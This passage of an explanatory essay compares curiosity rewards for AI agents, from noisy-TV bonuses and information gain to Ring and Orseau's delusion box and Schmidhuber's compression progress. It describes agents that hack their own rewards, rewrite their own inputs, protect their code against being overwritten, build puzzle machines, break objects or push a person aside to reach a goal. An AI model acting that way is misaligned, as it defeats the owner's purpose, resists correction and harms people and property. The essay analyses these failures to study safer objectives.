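The bonus is zero if the observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs, even if the agent couldn't have predicted it. Suppose a wall takes on a random colour at every step. This step's colour doesn't help to predict the next one, and training penalises every update to z. Training therefore favours a model that predicts the colour will be random and doesn't record in z which one appeared.

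Tinker and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes with a duck-shaped agent that sees an 8-by-8-pixel image. In the first maze, a nearby exit on the left gives a reward of 1. An exit on the right is further away, behind an obstacle, and gives either 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. In half of the experiments, the walls near the worse exit changed colour at every step. They trained 360 agents of each type for 500 episodes each and recorded how often the agents chose the better exit in the last ten episodes.

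Agents with a prediction-error bonus chose the better exit significantly less often when the walls changed colour, and some went round in circles near those walls. Agents with the belief-based bonus did no worse when the walls changed. In a series of three larger mazes, where the correct exit moved from one side to the other, agents with only a prediction-error bonus again did worse with changing walls in every maze, while agents with the belief-based bonus did not do worse in any.

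These are strong results against noise that an agent can only watch. Unlike the inverse-model filter, the belief-based bonus also doesn't depend on whether the agent can influence what it sees. A robot can earn it by looking through a window to find out whether the street is wet. But the duck had no objects to move or break, so the study doesn't show how such an agent would behave around them.

It also didn't include a remote control. A channel stays on until the next press, so remembering it helps the agent predict the next picture. Each press should therefore change the agent's beliefs, by up to 4.9 bits if there are 30 channels. Shards also stay where they fall, so the agent's beliefs would change each time a vase broke and it saw how the pieces were arranged. Rewarding changes in belief solves the problem of flicker, but an agent may still be able to earn the bonus by making lasting random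 changes.

Other methods try to reward only what the agent can still learn. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several forward models and uses the variance of their predictions as the bonus. After enough random channel changes, the models should settle on the same average picture, and the bonus should fade. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) separates out the part of each outcome that comes from chance, so that the agent gets little reward for it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* rewards improvement in prediction, and cites evidence that people also monitor how fast they are learning. Ordinary prediction error could reward a robot even for breaking its hundredth vase, because no two vases break in quite the same way. Under any of these other rewards, the robot should gain almost nothing from the hundredth, though it might still break the first few to learn what happens.

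### A language model surprised by its own answer

Researchers have also used surprise to train language models. In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve maths problems. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program checks the final result. Such models often settle on one style of solution too early. The researchers first tried counting similar answers, but most answers fell into the same few groups, so the counts were little help in identifying new ones.

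They therefore used the model's own probabilities. For a question q and an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) · Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token oₜ just before writing it. B is the average surprisal per token, and its exponential is the *perplexity* of the answer. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. An answer earns more if it is unusual by the model's own standards.

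Random text would be very surprising, and the model could produce it as easily as the agent in the maze could press the remote. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward r:

r_total = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

ω sets the weight of the bonus, κ its cap and α its scale. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω and α are 1, and κ is 2. A correct answer then earns 1.1 if B = 0.1 and 1.4 if B = 0.4. Wrong answers with the same values of B earn −0.9 and −0.6. The model gains most from unusual correct answers and loses most from confident mistakes. The bonus is capped at 0.5 here, so wrong gibberish earns at most −0.5.

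The bonus raised the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 48.2 to 50.6 across four sets of maths problems. On one set from AIME, a difficult school competition, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. Keeping the bonus at full strength throughout training left the average at 48.2, the same as with no bonus. The best results came from a bonus that started strong and was later reduced in steps.

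The bonus also affected the model's confidence. At the start of ordinary training, correct answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones, so confidence was a useful sign of correctness. This difference gradually disappeared, which Dai and colleagues call *calibration collapse*. With the bonus, the difference remained throughout training.

The model in this study neither observes nor changes an outside world. The surprise comes from its own choice of words, and only the checking program reacts to the answer. The reward passes the window-and-vase test trivially, because the model has no way to break anything. But this depends on where the text goes. If the model were writing commands for a computer, the same formula would give a larger bonus for an unusual command, including one that deleted the owner's files.

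## The alarm machine: varied observations against evidence about the world

Suppose a robot has two coins. It knows that the first is fair, and that the second has either two heads or two tails, but not which. It can't predict the first toss of either coin, so a surprisal bonus gives it 1 bit for each. But the robot can learn something new about the coins only by tossing the second one, and after one toss it knows whether that coin has two heads or two tails.

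Information gain distinguishes between these tosses. It is based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the agent gives probability p(θ) to each possible value θ of an unknown, the entropy is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ)

The entropy is zero if the agent is certain, and log₂ n if it considers n values equally likely. The information gain of an action a is the agent's present entropy minus the average entropy it expects after the next observation o:

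IG(a) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | a, o)]

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* derives an equivalent form that is often easier to compute:

IG(a) = H(o | a) − E[H(o | a, θ)]

The first term is the expected surprisal of the observation. The second is the average surprisal that would remain if the agent already knew θ, so it measures noise. For the fair coin, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the coin with two identical sides, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the chance of heads is 3/4, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The noise averages 0.5 bits, so the first toss has an information gain of 0.31 bits.

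### A limit on the total

The expected gains about a fixed unknown have a limit. Each step's gain is the entropy before the step minus the expected entropy after it, so when we add up the steps, everything between the first and last terms cancels:

total expected gain = H(prior) − E[H(θ | everything observed)] ≤ H(prior)

The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent starts with. The total information it can expect to gain is at most the prior's entropy, because the entropy left at the end can't be negative. A robot looking for a key that is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers can expect to gain at most 3 bits about the key's location, however long it searches.

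The limit applies to the average. In a single run, an observation can leave the agent less certain, for instance if a blurry glimpse reduces its confidence about a drawer from 90% to 50%. The limit also requires the unknown to stay fixed. If someone moves the key every night, the agent can gain 3 new bits every morning, just as each press of the remote control gives it a new channel to find out about.

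### Estimating the gain with neural networks

A robot that learns how its surroundings work has far more unknowns than eight drawers, and the exact change in its beliefs is usually impossible to calculate. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) developed an early approximation of an objective that *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) had studied in theory. For each connection, VIME's neural network stores a bell curve instead of the usual single number. The curve's width reflects how unsure the agent is about that number. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bell curves before and after the agent takes a new observation into account. This divergence, averaged over the possible observations, equals the information gain.

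The VIME paper tests its exploration bonus on three simulated control tasks that give a reward only at the goal, such as getting a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents with a prediction-error bonus also did poorly. Agents with the VIME bonus succeeded in most cases.

Houthooft and colleagues divide each bonus by a typical bonus from recent runs, so the agent keeps receiving about the same bonus for an ordinary step even when little is left to learn. They argue that this does no harm because the differences between steps vanish once the model is fully trained. But the division also removes the limit on the agent's total reward, which can then exceed the entropy of its prior.

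*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* describes a current alternative, which uses the disagreement among several networks to estimate information gain. The paper proves that, in a broad class of noisy environments, the gain from each step fades to zero as the agent collects data. It also tests whether subtracting the noise matters, using a version of the car task with random disturbances and a limit of 1,000 steps per run. Agents that planned ahead with information gain solved the task in 18 of 20 runs when the noise varied with the car's position and speed, and in 17 of 20 when it was constant. With only the first term, which includes the noise, they solved it in 8 and 10 runs, respectively.

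The bonus can also fade too fast. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove that the information gain about an action's results shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of tries. A count-based bonus shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N, which matches the rate at which the agent's possible error shrinks. If the information bonus has a fixed weight, an agent that has been unlucky with the best action may therefore never try it again. Taking the square root of the information gain solves this, but makes the bonus behave like a count-based one. For a task that stays the same, they find no advantage in using information gain over counting visits.

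### A machine with an alarm and a display

Viteri and colleagues use an imaginary machine to prove that an agent can maximize its bonus and still pass up evidence about the world. The machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. Its display shows one of two digits in one of two colours, which makes four possible observations, labelled 0 to 3.

The agent has three buttons, and its first press permanently sets the machine's mode. The *inspect* button makes the display show, in a random colour, whether the alarm will ever ring, and then turns the display off. The two *play* buttons each make the display show a random label and leave the display on.

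After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. At a display step in play mode, the agent's button choice determines the digit and a fair coin determines the colour. In inspection mode, the agent always observes 0 at display steps. In both modes, the agent observes at each alarm step whether the alarm rings. It can't influence the alarm, and if it chose play, it can't go back to get the answer.

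The agent knows all these rules. Its only uncertainty is about the alarm. It gives a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The entropy is

½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 3 + … = 2 bits

One of these bits is about whether the alarm will ring, and the other is about when. If the alarm rings, the delay has an entropy of 2 bits, but it rings only half the time, so the delay contributes 1 bit on average.

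Viteri and colleagues count policy A as at least as good as policy B if a program could use A's record to produce a convincing imitation of B's. The program may use random numbers, but it has to work in every possible world without knowing which one it is in. A program can imitate a playing agent's record from an inspecting agent's by copying the alarm observations and tossing coins for the colours. It can't do the reverse, because at any finite time silence fits both an alarm that never rings and one that rings later. A program that has to supply the missing answer will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, so inspection is strictly better by this standard.

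### What each reward makes the agent do

| Reward | Best first action | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | Play | Total over any 64 or more steps |
| Surprisal ("Shannon") | Play | Every discount between 0 and 1 |
| "Square" surprise | Play | Every discount between 0 and 1 |
| Empowerment | Play | Every discount between 0 and 1 |
| Information gain | Inspect | Every discount between 0 and 1 |
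| Brier gain | Inspect | Every discount between 0 and 1 |

With the pseudo-count bonus, the agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for a label it has seen N times. An inspecting agent sees at most two labels other than 0 in its lifetime, one at startup and one if the alarm rings. Over 64 steps, it earns at most about 16. An agent that keeps pressing the second play button also sees labels 2 and 3 about 16 times each and earns about 24.

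With surprisal, inspecting and playing both earn an average of 2 bits at the first step. Inspection shows a yes-or-no answer in a random colour, and play shows one of four random labels, so the bonus is the same for an answer and for noise. After that, a playing agent earns 1 bit at every display step, while an inspecting agent earns nothing. At the first alarm step, the playing agent earns an average of 0.81 bits and the inspecting agent 0.5, because the playing agent hasn't seen the answer and can't predict the alarm as well. The Square reward, which is minus the probability that the agent gave to what it observed, also favours playing.

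Empowerment here means the agent's control over a later observation. It is 1 bit at each display step while the display is on, and zero otherwise. An agent that maximizes empowerment keeps the display on so that it can continue to change the digit.

Information gain assigns no value to the display, because the agent already knows how it works. The *Brier gain*, another reward for changes in belief, is the sum of the squared changes in the probability of each possible world. It also favours inspection.

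### Why the undiscounted total doesn't favour inspection

The result for information gain depends on the discount. From the prior, we can calculate how many bits the agent expects to have gained at each point:

| | At startup | After 1 alarm step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |
| Play | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 2 |

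The inspecting agent is ahead at every finite time, so any discount favours it. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is about 1.68 bits for inspection and 1.27 for play. Without a discount, the total over an unlimited future is 2 bits for every policy, so an agent that maximizes it has no reason to inspect rather than play. The same holds for the Brier gain, which totals 2/3 for every policy.

How much the playing agent loses by this is debatable. After ten silent alarm steps, it assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to the alarm ever ringing, so on average it is almost as well informed as the inspecting agent. Viteri and colleagues count it as worse because they require the imitation to work in every possible world, including the very unlikely ones where the alarm rings after a million steps. Someone who trusts the prior and can wait might not mind, but someone who must decide today whether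 to evacuate the building needs the answer now, and a discounted reward reflects that better.

This problem disappears when there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each a nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted totals of both information gain and Brier gain then always favour strictly better evidence.

### Three bits in stages or four at once

Rewarding changes in belief is not enough, because the result also depends on how the designer measures the change. In another example, an agent faces sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One possible first action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals the first three, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth.

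Viteri and colleagues compare four measures of the change. The two new ones come from earlier work on knowledge-seeking agents. The *Absolute* reward adds up the sizes of all the changes in probability, and the *Hellinger* reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. In the alarm machine, both favour inspection, even without a discount. Here, without a discount, the totals are:

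| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

We can check the Absolute reward by hand. If the agent learns everything at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen worlds each fall from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16, for a total of 15/8. If the agent learns only the first bit, eight worlds fall from 1/16 to 0 and eight rise from 1/16 to 1/8, for a total change of 1. The second and third bits each add another 1.

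With the Absolute and Hellinger rewards, the agent therefore gets more reward by learning less, as long as the discount is at least 0.9. Expected total information gain and expected total Brier gain depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end, so the agent can't increase them by learning in stages.

### Other rewards that miss the evidence

Four more examples use separate small environments. In the first, one action leads to one of two states, depending on a hidden fact, and another leads to one of the same two states at random. An agent rewarded for visiting the states evenly always takes the random action. The second example uses the *maximum occupancy principle*, which rewards unpredictable actions and unpredictable results. The best policy reads the hidden fact only a third of the time, because it gives equal probability to three outcomes, two of which are noise.

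The third is a method called *Diversity Is All You Need*, in which the agent learns several skills that an observer could tell apart by the states they lead to. Under the method's best policies, the agent reads the fact at most half the time.

The fourth reward is for *compression progress*, the improvement in how briefly the agent can describe its past observations. One of two buttons reveals a hidden fact, the other shows a coin toss, and the first observation then repeats forever. A compression program without information about which button is which can't distinguish the two resulting records. For any compression program the designer fixes in advance, the buttons can be wired so that a best policy presses the coin-toss button.

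Viteri and colleagues designed these examples to expose failures, so the examples don't show how common the failures are. They also assume perfect planning, while real agents learn by trial and error. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence by comparing six intrinsic rewards across many simulated environments with different structures. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering new states and for building an accurate model, while a novelty reward was best for visiting all states evenly. The ranking depended heavily on the environment, but combining information gain with novelty was always close to the best.

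Information gain also isn't always the best guide when time is short. Viteri and colleagues planned three-step policies for 22 small sets of worlds, then measured how well each policy's record could imitate the records of four-step policies. A score designed for this purpose had a smaller worst error than Brier gain in 18 sets and a larger one in two. They also prove that no general algorithm can calculate an ideal score of this kind for every policy.

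### The choice of unknown

Information gain leads to inspection in the alarm machine because the agent already knows the display's rules. If the colours instead came from a biased coin, and the agent considered every possible bias equally likely, it could learn about the bias by watching the display. The first colour would provide an information gain of about 0.28 bits, and 32 colours together would provide about 2 bits. Over 64 steps, a playing agent would gain about 4 bits in total and an inspecting agent about 2.3, so information gain would favour play.

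This wouldn't be a failure in the same sense, because the coin's bias is a real fact about the world. But an owner who bought the machine for its alarm would hardly care about the bias. They would have to make the alarm the only unknown in the reward to get the answer they want.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that a similar preference can make an agent do worse at its task. Their agent groups raw observations into a few abstract states and must also learn which observations belong to each state. It learns something about this grouping from every unfamiliar observation. If one action produces many different observations and another is better for the task, the agent chooses the first. It can keep doing so for the whole experiment if the number of possible observations is a little more than twice the number of episodes. The information it gains is about what the observations look like, so the reward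 again favours variety.

### The display stays off

The comparison by Viteri and colleagues ranks policies by evidence, not by safety. The policy that gathers the best evidence inspects the display, which permanently switches it off. Viteri and colleagues mention that simulating the display doesn't make the real one respond again, but their criterion doesn't penalize this, though the display's owner might consider it a loss. The agent's reward doesn't reflect this irreversible step because the agent already knows how the display works and so loses no information when it is switched off.

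Information gain, like a bonus for new positions, gives a robot no reason to avoid breaking a vase that is in its way. For example, the robot might break a vase it has already studied thoroughly to reach an unread meter behind it.

Play is irreversible too, since the agent gives up the startup answer. In another example from the paper, there are two unknown bits. The first action reveals one of them and all later observations are blank, so no policy can gather all the evidence. A robot with a single vase is in a similar position if it tries to learn both how much force breaks the vase and how well the vase would have held water for a year.

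Whether the information reward in the alarm machine is for observation-seeking novelty depends on the baseline, and the machine has no button for doing nothing that would define one. Suppose the display would have stayed on if the agent had left the machine alone. The agent can then earn the full undiscounted 2 bits by watching the alarm, without switching anything off. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching earns it 1.27 of the possible 1.68 bits. The other 0.41 bits are the reward for knowing sooner, and the agent can earn them only by switching the display off. With a penalty of more than 0.41 for switching it off, the agent would leave the display on and wait for the alarm.

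## The delusion box and the puzzle machine: can an agent manufacture information?

In the alarm machine, the agent could only choose which existing facts to learn about. A more capable agent might also rewrite the signals from its own sensors, or build a device that keeps producing new facts for it to learn. It could then collect a bonus for learning without finding out anything its owner would want to know.

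Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their signals. Their imaginary *delusion box* stands between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program d for the box. The box takes the world's true output oᵉ and passes a processed version on to the agent:

oₜ = d(oᵉₜ)

At first, d leaves everything unchanged. But the agent can replace it with a program that shows a sunny beach wherever the camera points.

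### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box. They compared four kinds, all ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. Each treats a possible world as a program that turns actions into observations, and gives every such program a prior probability. The agent then plans its actions to maximize expected *utility*, a score that depends on the history h of its actions and observations.

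| Agent | Utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Shows itself a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, halved for each step of delay | Shows itself the observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), at a fixed distance in the future | Does not use it consistently |

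Here ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the worlds that could have produced the history h. It falls as observations rule worlds out, so the knowledge-seeking agent does best by ruling out as much as it can.

The reward-seeking agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. If it assigns probability P to having a box, using the box is worth at least P per step, because the box can show a reward of 1 forever. If the agent would otherwise average a reward of r̄, not using the box is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) per step, even assuming perfect rewards in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that it has one.

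Aslanides (2016) shows this on a small scale in *AIXIJS*. A reward-seeking agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile let the agent modify itself so that everything it observed brought the maximum reward. When this second tile came within the agent's planning range of six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight to it. After modifying itself, it had no incentive to do anything useful.

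The goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box because it is quicker. If the box can produce the right observations in three steps and achieving the goal without it takes ten, the agent uses the box once it estimates the chance that it has one at more than 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeking agent tries to minimize prediction errors. An ideal predictor makes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on the true world q, where ρ(q) is that world's prior probability. For a complicated world with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is about 1,000 errors. Learning only that the box exists takes fewer errors, and the agent can then avoid the rest by using the box to block out the world.

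Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, introduced in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, gains nothing by programming its own observations. Suppose it considers eight worlds equally likely, each with a box. If it watches a film it programmed itself, all eight worlds remain possible and its utility stays at −1. If it looks at the real world and gets three answers that each rule out half of the remaining worlds, its utility rises to −1/8. In general, no program in the box can lower ρ(h) below the total probability of the worlds with a box, but real observations can.

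Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, although they give proofs where they can. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is also narrower than it appears in the table, because it concerns a version that already knows how the world will respond to its actions but still scores itself by the prior. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. An agent that doesn't use the box consistently may still use it occasionally.

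Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can overwrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent then behaves like one whose only aim is to survive, since it can collect a reward of 1 for as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, but it keeps studying the world. They conclude that it may be the most suitable design for a general AI, and they say it is interested in every part of its environment. That interest could be destructive, since the agent might break a vase to learn what is inside.

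### When surprise is not information

Each of these worlds is a deterministic program, so every observation that the agent couldn't predict gives it information by ruling out some worlds. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that a surprise-seeking agent explores well in such worlds but gets distracted by noise in random ones.

The reward −ρ(h) has this weakness. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists it as the Square reward, which favored play over inspection in the alarm machine. Aslanides tested it in a ten-by-ten maze with a source of random observations. The agents with the Square and Shannon rewards stayed with the noise and didn't explore, while an agent with an information-gain reward explored normally. So an agent that resists the delusion box may still get stuck watching random noise.

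Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore reward the agent for gaining information about which world it is in, and allow those worlds to include chance. They show that their agent doesn't count noise as information, learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

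A trap is bad for learning because the agent can no longer tell the remaining possibilities apart. For a robot at the bottom of a dark pit, every theory about the rest of the house predicts the same darkness, so no later observation can favour one over another.

Suppose a robot has 20 bits left to learn about a house, plus 1 bit about what lies under a hatch. Opening the hatch has a 10% chance of dropping the robot into a pit for good. If it opens the hatch first, it expects to learn 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 bits. If it leaves the hatch until last, it learns all 21. If it doesn't discount future information, it will therefore explore the house first and then open the hatch, since a fall would no longer keep it from learning anything else.

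This caution protects the agent's own options. A broken vase isn't a trap, because the robot can keep exploring around the shards. The robot has a reason to spare an object only while it can still learn from it. It wouldn't shred a letter it could still read and learn from, but after reading the letter it would have no reason to spare it.

### A machine that makes puzzles

The compression-progress reward also aims to ignore noise. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, rewards an agent for finding a shorter way to store everything it has observed:

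r_intrinsic = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

C(p, h) is the number of bits that the compression program p needs to store the history h. The agent tests both its old and new programs on the same history, so the reward measures only the improvement. In a dark room, the agent soon earns nothing because it can already compress its observations almost completely. It earns nothing from white noise because no program can compress it. The agent earns a reward when it discovers a pattern it had missed. For example, the digits of π look random, but a short program can produce all of them.

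Schmidhuber argues that this reward helps to explain science, art and even jokes. He wants the agent to find patterns that it can learn, or to create them. The paper explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal to give an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected from the audience. He recalls in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk, arguing that an agent could make far more compression progress by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

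Suppose the machine picks a random 128-bit key, encrypts a million zeros with it, and prints the result followed by the key. The encrypted digits look random without a way to use the key, so the old program needs about 1,000,128 bits for the digits and the key. The new program stores the key, a short decryption routine and an instruction to write a million zeros. The agent receives a reward of about a million bits, less the length of the routine, for learning that a machine it built had encrypted a string of zeros.

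Whether a second run yields as much reward depends on what the designer means by the old program. If the old program is the agent's stored encoding of this particular history, every new key saves another million bits. If it is a general method that has learned to look for keys, it can compress the second stream as soon as the key arrives, and the improvement is close to zero. The agent would then have to keep inventing new kinds of puzzle to keep earning reward.

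An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows how the machine works would gain much less. Its only unknown is the key, which has an entropy of 128 bits, so by the limit on total information gain it can expect to learn at most 128 bits, however long the stream. It can test every possible key against the digits. After about 140 digits, usually only one key still fits, so it learns nothing new from seeing the key printed. A real computer can't do this, because trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

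### Does it matter how long the search takes?

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. A program expands a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. An agent with limited computing power needs about 2ⁿ bits to store the sequence, but only about n once it has seen the seed. The saving can be as large as we like, though hardly anyone would find the sequence interesting.

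Looks points out that the saving depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores time, the seed saves nothing, because a program can store a short stretch of the sequence and search for the seed that produces it. Schmidhuber also describes a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the time lowers the total by one bit. Looks estimates that under this measure the seed saves only about log n bits.

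The saving is so small because the sequence is so long. Writing out 2ⁿ bits takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which adds about n bits to the measure even with the seed. Searching through the seeds takes about n · 2ⁿ steps, which adds only log n bits more. Yudkowsky's machine prints only a million digits, which takes far less time than a search through 2¹²⁸ keys. Under the same measure, its output comes to about 275 bits without the key and 148 with it, so the key would save about 127 bits rather than a million.

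Looks acknowledges that this doesn't help the agents Schmidhuber has in mind, because they are too limited to carry out the search. Looks suggests weighting data differently, so that progress on faces or books counts but progress on random-looking digits doesn't. This would stop the puzzle machine if the designer anticipated it. But an agent that can build one machine can also build others, perhaps one that prints encrypted books.

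### Three rewards for the same machine

The objection affects surprise, compression progress and information gain differently. The table gives approximate rewards in bits for an agent that already understands the machine well enough to use the key when it appears. The first two rows are for agents that can't search through the keys, and the last is for an ideal reasoner.

| Reward | A million random digits | A million encrypted zeros | Then the key |
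|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 128 |
| Compression progress | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Information gain about the key | 0 | 128 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise doesn't need encryption, since coin tosses give it just as much reward. If the machine kept printing, the agent would even have a reason not to read the key, because reading it would make the remaining digits predictable. An agent rewarded for compression progress needs both the encrypted digits and the key, so plain noise doesn't reward it, but it is still vulnerable to a machine that turns noise into puzzles.

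The agent can gain at most 128 bits of information per key, but every new key is a new unknown. It could gain the same amount more easily by shaking 128 coins under a cup and then lifting the cup. As with the alarm machine's display, whether this gain counts depends on which unknown the reward is about. If that unknown is how the world works, the tosses are only noise. If it is the current state of everything in the room, the agent can gain 128 bits as often as it likes.

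An ideal agent therefore can't learn anything new from a message it wrote itself, which is why the delusion box is no use to it. But it can create a new fact by leaving something to chance, and then learn that fact. An agent with limited computing power could also program the box to show encrypted digits, and the neural network that makes its predictions might keep failing to predict them, even though another part of the agent wrote the program. Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't rule this out, because it relies on unlimited computing power.

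Compression progress can count as observation-seeking under the window-and-vase test, because the agent could make progress by watching apples fall and working out the law of gravity. But a limited agent might make far more progress with a machine it has to build, and it could take the parts from its owner's laptop.

### Paying only for old facts

A natural reply is to reward the agent only for learning facts that were settled before it first acted. If θ₀ stands for those facts, the reward at each step is

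r_intrinsic = H(θ₀ before the observation) − H(θ₀ after it)

The key of a new puzzle machine isn't part of θ₀, so learning it adds nothing to the agent's gain. The same is true of newly tossed coins, channels the agent changes at random, and the pattern in which shards fall, unless these also reveal something about θ₀. The agent therefore can't raise the limit on its total gain by making new puzzles.

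This rule is harder to apply to compression progress, which scores the agent's whole stream of observations. Suppose the agent photographs an old painting, encrypts the picture and later reveals the key. The painting is an old fact, but the encrypted copy is new data, and decrypting it would still look like progress.

The designer must also choose carefully which facts to include in θ₀. Suppose the machine derives its key from tiny irregularities in a sensor that was there before the agent. The key then reveals up to 128 bits about the past. If the laws of physics are deterministic, almost any later event reveals something about the earlier state of the world. A short list of facts, such as what is in the cupboards and which pipes leak, avoids this problem better than "everything that was already true".

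But a fixed list soon goes out of date. If a storm brings down a tree, the agent gets no bonus for noticing it, although its owner would want to know. The designer could instead include later facts that would have been the same if the agent had done nothing. This rule would include the fallen tree and still exclude the puzzle machine, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the agent.

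### The table has an inside

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to check which incentives such a rule removes. They draw a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if influencing X is a means for it to gain utility. For an agent that makes a single decision, such as choosing a policy, they prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when it contains a path of the form

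decision → X → utility

With an unrestricted reward, a path runs from the agent's decision through the new key and the agent's beliefs to its reward. If the reward depends only on beliefs about θ₀, and the key reveals nothing about θ₀, this path is gone. The agent also can't have a control incentive over θ₀, since its decisions don't affect the past.

But the agent can still build a telescope, which changes what it observes and therefore what it believes about θ₀. This gives it a control incentive over the telescope and the materials for making one. It can also cut an object open to learn what is inside, which was already a fact before the cut, even if nobody had seen it.

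A wooden tabletop two metres long, one metre wide and three centimetres thick contains 60 million cubic millimetres of wood. Suppose each is equally likely to be light or dark, independently of the others, and θ₀ includes all their shades. Only about 4.2 million are on the surface, so a robot can earn about 4.2 million bits by looking at the table from every side. To earn the other 56 million or so, it needs a scanner or a saw. Restricting the reward to old facts removes the incentive to manufacture puzzles but leaves a large incentive to take things apart.

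Everitt and colleagues describe a similar partial repair for a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. The designer can instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. This removes the incentive to change opinions but keeps the incentive to find posts that the model predicts users will click on. The designer of a recommender wants that remaining incentive, but in a curious robot it may include an incentive to use the saw.

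### Removing the incentive to open things

The designer can also block the path through a particular object. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call *delicate* parts of the state, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A *path-specific objective* scores an action a as if the delicate part Z had developed the way it would have under a default action ā:

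score(a) = U(a, Z under ā)

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates the value of pushing as if the person would still be on the path afterwards. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

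A designer could treat the condition of the vases and the table in the same way, with inaction as the default. The score for breaking a vase would then count only what the robot could have seen with the vase intact, so it would get no reward for exposing the inside. If a vase broke by accident, the robot could still earn a bonus by studying the shards.

The designer has to name the delicate objects and estimate what the robot would have observed if nothing had disturbed them. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't in general identify these effects over more than one step. The designer can replay the same events with the vase intact in a simulator, but has to rely on assumptions to make that comparison in a real house.

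Even a correct comparison removes only the agent's motive to change the object. The agent may still change it as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and Everitt and colleagues don't count side effects as part of a control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues saw such side effects in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect.

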